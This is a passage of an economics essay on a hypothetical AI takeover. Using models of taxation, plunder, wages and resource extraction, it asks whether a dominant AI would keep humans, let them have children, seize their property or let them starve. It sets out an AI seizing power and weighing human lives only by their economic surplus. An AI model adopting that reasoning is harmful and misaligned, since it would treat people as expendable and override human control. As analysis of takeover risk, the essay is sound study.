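In Ricardo's own example, Portugal makes both wine and cloth with less labour than England but still gains by buying English cloth. He was comparing trade with no trade. He took it for granted that both countries would go on existing, so he didn't ask whether Portugal would gain even more by seizing England, removing the English and sending its own weavers. A dominant AI might not take the continued existence of humans for granted.

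Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee any minimum value for human work. If an hour of the doctor's work were worth 20 cents in medicine and one cent in engineering, she would still have a comparative advantage in medicine, but she would earn too little to live on. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* makes this point about ordinary workers, who could keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks at a fraction of today's wages.

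### When a person is worth keeping

Write v for what a year of someone's work is worth to the AI, c for the cost of her upkeep and g for the cost of supervising her. Write k for what the AI could earn in a year by giving the land, energy and materials she uses to machines instead. The AI gains by keeping her if

v − c − g > k.

The left side is her surplus. Each cost should count only once, so if machines could use the field that feeds her, its loss belongs in k, and c covers only what the AI spends in addition, such as medicine and tools. Thompson's footnote gives a reason to expect v to be positive, but a positive v isn't enough.

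Suppose a woman repairs power lines and no machine can do the job. Her work is worth 100 units a year to the AI, her upkeep costs 20 and her supervision 5, and the resources she uses would yield 30 if they went to machines instead. If engineers then develop a robot that can do the same work, her work can't be worth more to the AI than the robot would cost, since the AI could use the robot instead.

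| Yearly cost of a robot doing her work | Value of her work | Her surplus | Yield of the same resources in machines | AI's gain from keeping her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robot can do it | 100 | 75 | 30 | 45 |
| 60 | 60 | 35 | 30 | 5 |
| 55 | 55 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | −15 | 30 | −45 |

The AI stops gaining from her work once the robot costs less than 55, although her upkeep is only 20. She has to be cheaper than the robot by enough to make up for what the AI could otherwise do with the resources she uses. The table may also overstate her value, because better machines would probably get more out of the same land and energy, which would raise k. If the AI had more land and energy than it could use, however, k would be close to zero and she would be worth keeping until the robot's cost fell to 25.

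A rough calculation suggests that k could be large if energy were scarce. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person, and the food a person eats supplies about 100 watts. A solar farm on the same land would produce roughly 10,000 to 20,000 watts, averaged over day and night, which is enough to run several of the most powerful AI chips. An AI could feed people from less land, and it might cover the deserts with solar panels before it touched any farms. But feeding a person is an inefficient use of good land unless she does something that chips and robots can't.

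### How many people the AI would keep

The condition applies to each person separately, so it also determines how many people the AI keeps. Thompson uses a single figure for what the AI collects from humanity, which hides the choice of how many to keep.

Suppose the first million workers can do jobs worth 100 units each to the AI, the second million jobs worth 80, the third 60 and the fourth 40. With the same costs as before, a worker has to produce at least 55 to be worth keeping, so the AI keeps three million people and gains 75 million units a year. If robots can do any of these jobs for 60 units, the AI still keeps three million people, but its gain from keeping them falls to 15 million. If robots can do them for 50, it keeps nobody. The population could therefore stay the same for years while its value to the AI fell, and then lose its protection all at once. Real jobs differ more than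 these do, so the number of people kept would probably fall in stages, and those whose work was hardest to automate would be kept longest.

More than eight billion people are alive today, and there is no reason to expect the most profitable number for a dominant AI to keep to be anywhere near that. If that number were lower, the AI would have an economic reason to reduce the population, as a rancher does when he sells cattle because he has more than his grass can feed.

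Children are a further problem because they use the AI's resources for many years before they produce anything. Suppose a child costs 20 units a year for 18 years and then works for 45. If the AI can earn 5% a year on resources it invests elsewhere, she must produce about 32 units a year beyond her own costs as an adult to cover the cost of raising her. If it can earn only 1%, she must produce about 11. And if the AI expects robots to take over her work in 20 years, a child born today would work for only two years, too short a time to repay the cost.

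An AI could thus have good reason to protect every working adult but no reason to let them have children. It would also have little reason to feed people too old to work, unless younger people worked harder because they expected the same care later.

### A tax the AI can use

A tax is useful to the AI only if people pay it in something the AI wants. Dollars are worthless to a ruler that could seize goods without them. Much of what people do for one another is also worthless to the AI. Suppose a town has 60 zinc miners and 40 barbers, and the miners pay the barbers for haircuts. The haircuts would count as output in economic statistics, but the AI gets only zinc. For the AI, the barbers are part of the cost of keeping the miners, so it would do better with fewer barbers.

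Economists who expect human work to survive automation often have in mind work that people value because another person does it. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, discusses this "relational sector" early on as a candidate for what will stay scarce. Its workers might earn good wages from human customers, but a dominant AI would have no use for a sympathetic nurse except to get patients back to work. It could make the nurse work in a mine instead, but then only the value of her mining would count toward whether she produces more than she costs to keep.

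### What machines could not do in late 2026

An AI that took power in late 2026 would have needed people badly. AI systems by then wrote much of the software at leading technology companies and could do many kinds of office work, though people still checked a good deal of it. But people did nearly all the physical work that computing depends on. They mined and shipped the metals, strung the power lines, built the data centres and kept the chip factories running. Robots worked well in factories and warehouses that people had arranged to suit them, but no robot could go into an unfamiliar building and repair the wiring as reliably as an electrician.

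In some economic forecasts, physical work also gains value before machines take it over. In each scenario of Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, employment shifts from cognitive occupations to other occupations. In the most extreme scenario, national output is 32% higher by 2030 and cognitive wages are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in other occupations grow faster than they would have.

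Thompson's argument is strongest in this situation, because an AI that killed the electricians would soon lose its power supply. But the AI would also gain a great deal from robots that could replace the electricians, and the people it taxed would be the obvious ones to build them. The AI's need for these people would protect them only until they finished the robots, or until it could finish the robots without them.

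### What human work is worth when machines can do all of it

Several economists have asked what happens to wages once AI can do every job. Wages are a useful guide to v, because in a competitive market an employer pays a worker about what her work adds to output. An AI that owned everything might leave her much less than that, but it couldn't get more from her than her work adds.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that computing power can do any job, if necessary by controlling machines, and that the supply of it keeps growing. A person who does a job then saves the computing power that would otherwise have done it. In the long run, her wage approaches

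computing power needed to replace her × what a unit of computing power adds to output.

If replacing a year of a worker's labor takes 500 units of computing power and each unit adds 0.2 to output, her wage is 100. Her wage stays near 100 even if the economy becomes a million times larger. If better software could do her job with 50 units, her wage would fall to 10.

Restrepo also explains why comparative advantage doesn't reserve any essential industry for people. Suppose AIs did all the engineering and people refined all the zinc. Computing power would grow every year while the number of people stayed the same, so the economy would have ever more engineering and too little zinc. The AIs would have to start refining zinc too, and nobody would then pay people more for zinc than it cost AIs to refine it. Thompson's AI would face the same shortage if it left zinc refining to humans while its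 other activities grew.

Some jobs might stay entirely human in Restrepo's model because growth doesn't depend on them. He suggests hospitality and live performance as examples. Wages in these jobs would be below the cost of automating them, since otherwise machines would do the work.

Restrepo nevertheless finds that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI. If they earned less, some could go back to working without AI and total output would rise, which can't happen in an economy that already uses everyone efficiently. The proof assumes that only computing power and human skill are scarce. If land is scarce too, people who want to work without AI must compete with it for space. Restrepo thinks this is a limited problem, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and partly because people own the land and would collect the rent. A dominant AI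 could take the land, which would remove his second reason.

Human work would also become a tiny share of all work. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 operations a second and that all computers together might eventually perform 10^54. Ten billion brains would then supply about one part in 10^26 of the total. Each person could still produce more than she cost. But Olson's ruler takes care of his subjects because he loses revenue when their income falls, and this AI would lose only a tiny share of its revenue if they all stopped working.

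The change could come suddenly in some trades. In Restrepo's model, if computing power is plentiful and software is what limits automation, wages drop abruptly when AI learns the last task that a group of workers could do. A ruler that valued those workers only for their output would then lose its reason to keep them.

### Barnett on wages below subsistence

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, is more pessimistic than Restrepo because he gives more weight to resources that investment can't increase. In one version of his model, output Y depends on labour L, capital K (such as factories and roads) and land W:

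Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, where a + b + c = 1.

Here A stands for productivity, and the exponents measure how much each input contributes. The wage is what one more worker adds to output. An AI that can do any job counts as a worker, so building more AIs increases L.

Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1. If AIs multiply the workforce by 100 and nothing else changes, the wage falls by 84%. If capital also grows a hundredfold, the wage falls by 37%, because 100 times as many workers and machines share the same land. Productivity would then have to rise by 58% to restore the original wage.

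Barnett thinks that for many years AI could raise productivity by more than enough to offset its downward pressure on wages, so wages may well rise during that time. He doesn't think this growth can last, since even 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once invention slows down, each additional AI lowers wages.

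Before AI, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because people died, labour became scarcer and wages rose again. AIs would remove this limit, because they could keep working for any wage that covered their energy, and Barnett expects them to need less energy than people for the same work. He guesses that human wages have about a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100.

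Barnett says he is predicting low wages, not starvation. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to become much better off even as wages collapse, because they will also have income from investments. That may be right in an economy where people keep their property. But a ruler who wants people only for their work would still have workers whose work is worth less than the food they eat.

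### Smith's reply from limited computing power

Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at every job, but he points out that computing power will always be limited, and that people don't need it to do their own work. As long as AI has more valuable things to do, using it to see patients will waste computing power. He rejects the objection that computing power could become so abundant that the limit stops mattering, because a richer society would also find more valuable uses for it.

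He is right that computing power would never be free, but it could still become too cheap for human workers to compete with. In his example, one unit does five times as much work as the doctor, so an hour of her work can't be worth more than a fifth of the unit's price. When demand from engineering pushes that price up to $2,000, replacing her would cost $400, so hiring her at $200 saves money. If the price falls to $50, replacing her costs $10. If her keep costs $40 for each hour she works, she earns it only while a unit costs more than $200.

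Barnett and Smith disagree mainly about how cheap computing power will become compared with food, land and energy, rather than about comparative advantage. Smith thinks computing power may stay expensive because the cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years, which suggests that something other than energy limits the supply. This argument is reasonable for the next few decades but less convincing for an AI that could redesign the factories and run them for centuries.

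Smith also makes an exception for resources that both people and AI need. If an AI's owners could turn more energy into more AI, they might bid up the price of energy so far that other people couldn't afford food. He notes that agribusiness already takes most of the Colorado River's water and sometimes leaves nearby households short. When he republished the essay in 2026, he said it could be read as a case for limiting the land and energy that data centres use. He assumes throughout that people own the AI and that governments can restrain its owners, but nobody could impose such a limit on a dominant AI.

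### What else the AI could do with the wealth

Even people who produce a surplus may be worth more to the AI as something to plunder, if it can put their wealth to better use elsewhere. If plunder leaves nothing to take later, Thompson's condition for taxing reduces to T/S ≥ 1 − δ, where T is the yearly tax, S is what the AI could seize at once and δ is its discount factor. If it can earn a return of r a year on whatever it seizes, a unit next year is worth 1/(1 + r) units today. Putting that in place of δ gives

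T/S ≥ r/(1 + r).

Taxing humans is at least as good for the AI as plundering them only if the yearly tax is a large enough fraction of the wealth it could seize. The minimum fraction rises with the yearly return the AI can earn on its resources. It is about 5% at a return of 5%, 20% at a return of 25%, and 50% at a return of 100%, when the AI can double its resources every year.

The condition applies even to a perfectly patient AI. It might care as much about a paperclip made in a thousand years as about one made today, but if it seizes steel now and builds self-copying machines from it, it could have much more steel by then. Thompson infers patience from an AI's long life, but the discount factor in his formula also depends on how fast the AI can grow without people.

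Total wealth in rich countries is roughly five times yearly income. A ruler who took half of all income would collect about a tenth of that wealth each year, so he would prefer plunder if he could earn more than about 11% a year on the wealth elsewhere. That threshold would be higher for an AI because some of the wealth would be useless to it, but lower because people's upkeep would come out of the tax. Smith mentions that AI might bring about growth of 10% or 20% a year. Investments in an economy growing that fast would probably return at least as much, so a return of 11% doesn't seem far-fetched.

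### Clark's whales

The mathematician Colin Clark found a similar result for animals in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (1973). It was already clear that competing whalers might wipe out a species, since each expects the others to take any whale he spares. Clark showed that an owner with no competitors may also profit from exterminating a species if it breeds slowly enough.

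Suppose a company owns 1,000 whales, each worth one unit after the cost of catching it, and their number grows by 4% a year. The company can catch 40 a year forever, earning 40 units a year. Or it can catch all 1,000 now and invest the money, which at 10% interest brings in 100 units a year.

The cost of catching whales complicates this. Clark, Clarke and Munro (1979), in *The Optimal Exploitation of Renewable Resource Stocks*, give a rule for a sole owner of a fishery. Write x for the size of the stock, F(x) for its yearly growth, p for the price of the catch and c(x) for the cost of catching one unit. The owner should keep the stock at the size where

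F′(x) − c′(x)F(x)/(p − c(x)) = r.

The first term is how much extra growth a slightly larger stock would produce. The second is how much a larger stock lowers the cost of harvesting, since common animals are easier to find than rare ones. This saving can protect a slow-breeding species, because the last few whales may cost more to find than they would sell for. Humans would not have this protection from a dominant AI that knew where everyone was.

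Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, finds that even a patient sole owner may profit from wiping out a species. This can happen at any discount rate if the species needs some minimum number to survive and few enough are left. An AI that came to power after a war and found only a few thousand survivors might similarly decide that rebuilding the population wasn't worthwhile.

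People are more like dairy cows than whales, since the AI can tax their work for years without using them up. Clark's result therefore applies more directly to their land and possessions, which the AI can take only once. But it still counts against the idea that a robber with a monopoly will always look after what he robs. Olson's bandit spares his villagers because taxing them earns him more than plundering them and investing the proceeds would. His monopoly only ensures that he, rather than another bandit, collects the taxes.

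### Working horses

Working horses offer a fairly good test of the condition that people must produce more than they cost to keep. Owners kept most of them for profit, and the horses could neither bargain nor leave. Their number grew during the railway age, because passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations. The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at about 26 million in the 1910s. Cars, lorries and tractors then took over their work, and by 1960 only about 3 million were left.

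Horses never lost their comparative advantage in pulling things. Smith attributes their decline to the urban land they needed for stables and the amount of people's time they took up, both of which had become more valuable elsewhere. He notes that their food became cheaper. On American farms, though, feed mattered too, because it took up about a quarter of the cropland, and a farmer with a tractor could use that land to grow something to sell. In the terms used above, v fell because tractors could do the same work for less, while k stayed high.

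Owners slaughtered many horses, but much of the decline came from breeding fewer of them. A farmer who already had a healthy horse might keep it for another ten years, while a foal would take years to train and might never do enough work to cover the cost of its feed. This fits the calculation about children, in which existing workers can be worth keeping even when raising new ones is no longer worthwhile.

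The United States again has several million horses, mostly for riding, racing and companionship. Their owners pay to keep them because they enjoy having them, but a dominant AI would have no such reason to keep people.

The comparison with horses understates how adaptable humans are. A horse could do little except pull and carry, while people who lost farm work to tractors could learn to work in factories and offices. That flexibility has protected human wages through two centuries of automation, but it would help much less if a machine could learn the new jobs as quickly as people could.

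### When people cost more than they produce

Once people produce less than it takes to keep them, the AI loses its tax motive for protecting them, but this doesn't give it a motive to kill them. It can stop supporting and supervising them. If they can feed themselves, it then gives up only what their land and materials would yield in other uses.

Suppose clearing a valley of its inhabitants would cost 30 units once. If the AI could earn 5% a year elsewhere, it would gain from clearing the valley only if the land would yield more than 1.5 units a year. A high return elsewhere works in people's favour here, because an AI that could earn 50% wouldn't spend the 30 units unless the valley yielded at least 15 a year. People on fertile plains next to a power station would probably lose their land, while people in a remote mountain valley might keep theirs for a long time.

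Humans would not necessarily be safe if an AI left them alone. Roughly half of the world's people depend on food grown with synthetic fertiliser, which takes a lot of energy to make. An AI that took the gas and electricity for itself could starve billions of people without any interest in their deaths. If it needed little and found most of what it wanted elsewhere, people might live much as they had before. A negative surplus could therefore lead to anything from mass starvation to toleration, just as Olson's foragers might ignore a neighbouring tribe that wasn't worth enslaving or drive it off its land.

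Benzell and Fradkin's *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* discusses a common comparison between humans facing an AI and ants facing humans. The hopeful argument is that an AI would keep people around to work for it because it has better uses for its own time. Humans also have better things to do than carry crumbs, but they don't employ ants, partly because they can't tell an ant what to carry. People could understand an AI's instructions, but if the AI thought thousands of times faster than they did, explaining a job and checking the result might take it longer than doing the job.

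Thompson ends his paper with Adam Smith's remark that we get our dinner from the butcher's regard for his own interest, not from his benevolence, and he thinks the same may hold for an AI. But the butcher's self-interest feeds only people who can pay him. *The benevolence of the butcher*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the same remark to argue that automation could break the link between one person's profit and another's welfare. In its example, 10,000 people own all the AIs and robots and trade only with one another. Everyone else would have nothing to bargain with, since "you can't withdraw labour no one wants". Olson's subjects had some protection from a high tax because they would produce less under it, but that drop in production would no longer matter if no one wanted their labour.

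One reader replied that people wouldn't have to rely on anyone's benevolence, because states can tax the owners by force and voters can control the state. This answers the essay's scenario well, since humans there still command the police and the army, but it fails under a dominant AI that no voter can control.

### Paying an AI that wants nothing

People whose work an AI doesn't need might still follow Thompson's suggestion and pay it to limit the harm it does them. But being willing to pay doesn't mean they have anything the AI wants. Suppose waste heat from its factories costs people 1,000 units a year, and cooling the factories would cost the AI 50. Coase's argument implies a deal is possible, because people would gain far more than the AI would lose. But if everything they could offer is worth only 10 units to the AI, they can't cover that 50. A worse harm would make them more desperate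 for a deal but probably poorer, so they might have even less to offer.

Humans would also need something to offer that the AI couldn't just take. A dominant AI could take stored goods, but people might be able to promise future work instead, much as Leeson's villagers sold wax they had not yet collected. That promise is valuable only if the AI wants the work. If it does, people still have a surplus, and the ordinary argument for taxing them may apply.

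Paying an AI not to pollute could even make things worse. Once it learned that people would pay, it could demand a ransom by threatening to pollute more, including in places where it had no other reason to pollute. It would then have an interest in keeping people frightened.

The suggestion seems most plausible when the AI would lose almost nothing by sparing people. If it could spare a city by moving a factory a few kilometres, and lost only 0.01 units by doing so, people might persuade it by offering very little, perhaps a new kind of observation that only humans could make about themselves. They would do better to bargain earlier, while the AI still needs them to run its power stations. But the AI would have to keep the bargain after it stopped needing them, when they could no longer punish it for breaking it.

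## Human wealth that does not depend on human work

People whose work is worth nothing to an AI may still own a great deal. Barnett and colleagues expect most people to live well on investment income even after wages collapse. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect that once AI can do every essential job, the share of income going to physical capital such as computers and robots will approach 100%. They therefore favour giving everyone a stake in that capital, or paying everyone an income funded by taxes on it.

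This recommendation is for a world in which AI is aligned with human interests. A dominant AI could take the capital, and under Olson's argument it would have much less reason to spare people's property than to spare useful workers.

### Taxing effort and seizing assets

Olson's bandit leaves a farmer part of the harvest because the farmer would otherwise plant less next year. This motive protects future work and investment but not wealth people already own, because they cannot respond to a seizure by undoing their past saving.

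Land is the clearest case. Suppose machines do all the work on a field, and it earns its owner 10 units a year in rent. Whether a ruler takes 5 of those units or all 10, the field will be just as fertile next year. The revenue-maximising tax rate is 1/(1 + ε), and the elasticity ε is zero for land, so the rate is 100%. An owner who keeps nothing may stop repairing the drains, but an AI could send its own machines to repair them.

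A factory also keeps running when its owner changes, since most shareholders never set foot in it. A share is a claim on a company's profits that courts enforce, so the AI could stop honouring it instead of seizing it. But machines wear out, and a ruler who wants a working factory in twenty years needs somebody to pay for new ones. Human owners have some protection as long as the ruler needs them to pay.

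### Which taxes survive when wages shrink

Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, ask how a government that wants to help its people could raise money as AI replaces their work. Write h for labour's share of all income and e for the elasticity of labour supply, the percentage by which people work more when they keep one percent more of their pay. With the capital stock fixed, the most a government can collect from labour, as a share of output, is

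h/(1 + eh).

If e is 0.5 and labour earns two-thirds of income, that is half of output. If labour earns 1% of income, it is about 1% of output, and the revenue-maximising tax rate rises from 75% to more than 99% because output hardly falls when workers cut their hours.

A steady tax on consumption works better. It has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-time levy on existing wealth. If it doubles every price, savings of 1,000 units buy only 500 units' worth of goods, whether people spend them now or in ten years. Waiting doesn't avoid the tax, so the tax doesn't discourage saving. Korinek and Lockwood show that in an economy without labour, a government could keep raising this tax, share out the proceeds, and come as close as it liked to perfect equality. In practice, evasion and untaxed production at home would limit the tax.

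A government can also tax away all the rent from land, radio spectrum, satellite orbits or rare earth deposits without reducing output. A tax does harm when it falls on the normal return to capital, which is the minimum return someone needs to invest at all.

These taxes are attractive when a government gives the money back. A dominant AI would keep the money, and the taxes that reduced its output least would take nearly everything people own.

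Land would also stay worth taking. In one version of Korinek and Lockwood's model, output depends on capital and a resource in fixed supply, such as land, and that resource earns the same share of income however much capital there is. If land earns a tenth of all income today, it would still earn a tenth in an economy a thousand times larger, so human landowners would have more for the AI to take, even if they had contributed nothing to the growth.

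Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage in which an AI owns all the capital and humans tax it. In their simplest case, the best tax rate depends only on how patient people are, and is about 4% of the AI's capital a year. The humans are then the patient stationary bandits, and they leave the AI most of its capital so that it will grow. Only the AI can invest in this model, so the humans would lose that growth if they took everything. A dominant AI that could invest people's capital itself wouldn't have the same reason to leave it with them.

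### The capital levy problem

A capital levy is a one-time tax on wealth that already exists. Barro and Chari (2024), in *Taxation of Capital*, explain why it tempts even a government that cares only about its citizens' welfare. Taxes on future income or spending discourage work or saving, while a levy on existing wealth comes too late to discourage the work or saving that produced it. The government would like to take a lot today and promise never to do it again, but next year's government will face the same choice about whatever wealth exists by then.

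Suppose a woman has 100 units, which she can either consume or spend on a machine that will be worth 130 next year. The ruler promises to take only 20, so she expects to keep 110 and buys the machine. Once she has it, he can gain another 110 by breaking his promise. If she expects this, she consumes the 100 units and he gets nothing.

Acemoglu's strongest ruler ends up with nothing for the same reason. But people can defend themselves this way only with wealth they can still consume. They can't consume farmland or turn a power station back into the savings that paid for it. A ruler who takes over a rich society can therefore seize much of its wealth even if everyone expects it.

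Human governments have struggled to collect capital levies. Eichengreen (1989) argues in *The Capital Levy in Theory and Practice* that property owners in a democracy are sure to resist a levy, and that the resulting delay gives them time to move their wealth abroad. The Economics Observatory notes that levies in Germany and Austria after the First World War caused substantial capital flight, and that Hungary soon repealed its levy after large and small landowners joined forces against it. Eichengreen finds that levies succeeded only in cases like Japan after the Second World War, where an outside power imposed the levy and important parts of the democratic process were suspended. A dominant AI would have at least as much power as an occupying army, and people would have nowhere to send their wealth.

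Eichengreen also argues that a levy need not reduce later saving if it responds to an emergency that people can verify and the government can't cause. Savers then know that the government can't repeat the levy whenever it likes. A dominant AI probably couldn't offer that assurance, since it would decide what counted as an emergency.

### A landlord and a saver

Under Olson's rule, a ruler seizes an asset if the tax it would yield over his horizon is less than its value. A ruler who looks far enough ahead would therefore spare everything, but only if he would sell or use up whatever he seized.

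Suppose a ruler can earn 5% a year elsewhere. A field that earns 10 units of rent a year forever is then worth 10/0.05, or 200 units, to him. A permanent 50% tax on that rent is worth only 100 units. In general, if an asset earns y a year forever, the tax rate is t and the ruler can earn r elsewhere, the asset is worth y/r and the tax is worth ty/r. The tax is therefore worth less than the asset at any rate below 100%.

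A patient ruler may therefore still seize an asset that he could run as well as its owner. Olson's ruler holds back because his subjects might stop investing, but that risk matters to a ruler only if he expects to gain from their future savings.

For example, a landlord and a saver each own property that earns 100 units a year, and the ruler takes half. The landlord spends the 50 units he keeps. The saver spends 10 and invests 40 in new workshops, which earn 20% a year forever. Each year's investment adds 8 units to yearly output, and the ruler collects 4. At 5% interest, receiving 4 units a year forever is worth 80 units today.

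| Each year | Landlord | Saver |
|---|---|---|
| Income after tax | 50 | 50 |
| New investment | 0 | 40 |
| Value of that investment to the ruler | 0 | 80 |
| Extra income to the ruler if he seizes the property | 50 | 50 |
| Ruler's net gain from seizing it | 50 | −30 |

The ruler gains by robbing the landlord but loses by robbing the saver. The landlord may still be safe if the saver would take the robbery as a warning and stop investing, because the ruler would then gain 50 a year but lose 80. The landlord loses that protection if the ruler can convince the saver that he will take only land, or only property acquired before a certain date.

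The saver's protection weakens as she gets richer. If she spends whatever she keeps from the new workshops, then after eight years the ruler can take 82 units a year from her, while her yearly investment is still worth only 80 to him, so he gains by breaking his promise. If she foresees this, she will stop investing earlier, which gives him a reason to rob her earlier. She would be safer if she kept reinvesting most of her growing income.

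She also has to be a better investor than the ruler. If her workshops earned less than 12.5% a year, he would do better to take her 50 units and earn 5% on them himself. An AI that could build the same workshops would take the money, build them and keep the whole return. When a merchant saved from his earnings, he gave a king capital that wouldn't have existed without his work. People who no longer work can save only from property income, which the AI could take and invest itself.

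Human saving would probably become a small part of total saving. Suppose people start with half of all capital and everyone earns 20% a year on what they own. If people spend three-quarters of their income while AIs reinvest all of theirs, human capital grows by 5% a year and AI capital by 20%. After 30 years, people own less than 2% of all capital.

### Rulers who bind themselves

If the AI bound itself to a fixed tax, as Thompson suggests it might, that could also reassure people who save. The AI would benefit if they then produced enough extra to make up for what it could have seized.

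England after 1688 is the best-known case of a government that gained from such limits. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) describes two ways for a ruler to make his promises believable. He can build a record of keeping them, or he can submit to rules he cannot break. North and Weingast think a good record has seldom been enough, because a ruler who may lose a war cares little about his reputation afterwards.

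England's Stuart kings had little trust to lose among lenders and merchants. In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest but refused to return the principal, and the lenders didn't get it back until 1628. In 1640, under his son Charles I, the government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had put in the Tower of London for safety.

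In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament's supporters replaced James II with William and Mary. The Crown now needed Parliament's consent to raise new taxes or change the terms of its loans, and it could no longer dismiss judges at will. Lenders responded quickly, and government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s.

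The new constitution probably wasn't the only reason the debt grew. The later Stuarts had also borrowed more than a million pounds before they stopped payment in 1672, and North and Weingast accept that economic conditions contributed. They argue that these conditions can't explain why the debt grew so suddenly or so much, which seems reasonable.

North and Weingast give two reasons why the settlement lasted. Parliament's side had already removed two kings and could credibly threaten to remove another, and Parliament gave William enough tax revenue to fight a major war against France. Humans could not credibly threaten to remove a dominant AI. North and Weingast also think the earlier revolt against Charles I would probably have failed if he had had a standing army like those of the kings of France and Spain.

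Parliament's other advantage was that the king needed its money. In the 1630s, higher customs duties had almost allowed Charles I to manage without calling Parliament. North and Weingast add that medieval kings mostly honoured their debts, but that several repudiated them when a larger source of funds appeared.

This is a serious problem for Thompson's suggestion when humans supply very little of the investment. If they finance a thousandth of it, an AI could replace their whole contribution by investing about 0.1% more itself. The AI might well find a way to commit itself to keeping its promises, perhaps by building other systems that would stop it from breaking them, but it would gain almost nothing by doing so for human savers.

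### Other AIs that own property

A ruling AI might have a better reason to respect human property if other AIs also owned property. They could see a seizure of human assets as a warning, and then invest less, hide what they had or prepare to fight. Suppose the ruling AI could gain 100 units by taking everything humans own, and collects 100,000 units a year by taxing other AIs' new investments. If the seizure frightened them into investing 0.1% less, one year's lost taxes would cancel the gain.

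This argument holds even if humans invest nothing. It becomes stronger as they fall behind the rest of the economy, except where they own land or other assets whose value keeps up.

Seizing human property would deter other AIs from investing only if they believed they could be next. The ruling AI could tell them it would take property only from biological owners, which no AI would ever be. European settlers in North America took land from its native peoples while enforcing property rights among themselves, and the seizures didn't stop the settlers from investing.

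If the ruling AI took property from humans because they were no longer useful, other AIs would have more reason to fear the same treatment. An AI that expected newer models to overtake it might oppose such seizures to protect itself. People would also be safer if humans and AIs held shares in the same companies under the same laws, because the ruling AI would find it harder to rob one group without alarming the other.

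But AIs strong enough to make the ruling AI hesitate would also be strong enough to demand a share of the proceeds. If they were united, they could agree to divide human property while guaranteeing what each already owned.

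## Historical subjects who stopped being worth taxing

A ruler who protects people only for their revenue has no reason to keep protecting them once the revenue stops. Owners of working horses behaved roughly as this implies, but kings and landlords are a closer comparison. They had human subjects who became less valuable to them, and we know a good deal about how they responded.

### The king's moneylenders

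Jews settled in England under the king's protection after the Norman Conquest of 1066. The Church forbade Christians to lend at interest and the crown kept Jews out of most other trades, so Jews came to dominate moneylending, which landowners constantly needed. By the mid-thirteenth century, England had perhaps 3,000 to 5,000 Jews in a population of about four million.

Lawyers of the time held that Jews and everything they owned belonged to the king. He could seize their bonds, which were their borrowers' written promises to repay, whenever he liked. Barzel (1992) argues in *Confiscation by the Ruler* that kings so often held back because a king who seized the bonds could collect the debts only once and, as a Christian, could not go on lending at interest himself. A king who taxed the lenders shared in their profits every year.

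Suppose lenders have £10,000 out on loan at about 43% a year, the highest rate the crown allowed. They earn £4,300 a year, and a king who takes half of that collects £2,150. If he seizes the bonds, he gets £10,000 once and the yearly income ends. Whether he gains depends on what it would cost him to borrow the same sum. *The political economy of expulsion* (Koyama, 2010) reports that Italian bankers charged Edward I between 14% and 140% for loans. At 14%, seizing £10,000 saves him £1,400 a year in interest, which is less than the £2,150 in tax, but at 40% it saves him £4,000, so seizure is the better choice.

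Kings tried to protect this income. In 1190 a mob in York massacred the city's Jews, apparently to burn the records of what people owed them. Richard I was furious at the loss of revenue as well as the affront to his authority. From 1194 royal officials kept a copy of every Jewish loan in locked chests and enforced repayment. The copies protected the lenders' claims from another mob, but they also let the king see how much each lender had.

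His main way of collecting was the tallage, a tax that a lord could demand from his dependants whenever he chose. Barzel cites an estimate that Jews paid the crown about £3,000 a year in the later twelfth century. Later demands varied enormously:

| Date | Demand on England's Jews | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1211 | King John's tallage for his wars | £44,000 |
| 1230s | A typical tallage, with several years to pay | £3,000 |
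| 1241 | Henry III's first large tallage | £13,333 |
| 1244 | Henry III's second large tallage | £40,000 |

Officials didn't always collect what they demanded, but Koyama follows recent research in thinking that they collected most of the sums of the 1240s.

Henry III had no rival in taxing England's Jews, but he plundered them anyway. He had wars to pay for, and Parliament refused him new taxes after 1237. His two large tallages came to almost eighteen times the usual demand. To raise the cash, Jewish lenders called in loans early and sold bonds cheaply to courtiers, who then went after the borrowers' land. The tallages ruined several of the richest lenders, and the Jews became less valuable to Henry after he had overtaxed them. By 1256 he was promising a favourite money from them that he turned out not to have.

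Henry also refused to let the Jews leave England. In 1254 Elias of London asked permission for them to go, and officials turned him down. When Elias later escaped with his own bonds, Henry prosecuted him for carrying off royal property. The theory would lead us to expect this of a ruler who still hopes to collect something.

A few families paid most of the tax. Margolis, in *Evidence that the Majority of Medieval English Jews were not Moneylenders*, argues that the great majority of England's Jews could not have been professional lenders. The king protected this majority too, but his protection probably depended on the wealth of those few families, which the majority could not replace when he took it.

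### The expulsion of 1290

In 1275 Edward I, Henry's son, banned Jews from lending at interest. A tallage that year had raised disappointingly little, and Parliament gave him a tax on exported wool in return for the ban. On 18 July 1290 he ordered all Jews to leave England by 1 November. About 2,000 or 3,000 people left with what they could carry, and the king took their houses and their bonds.

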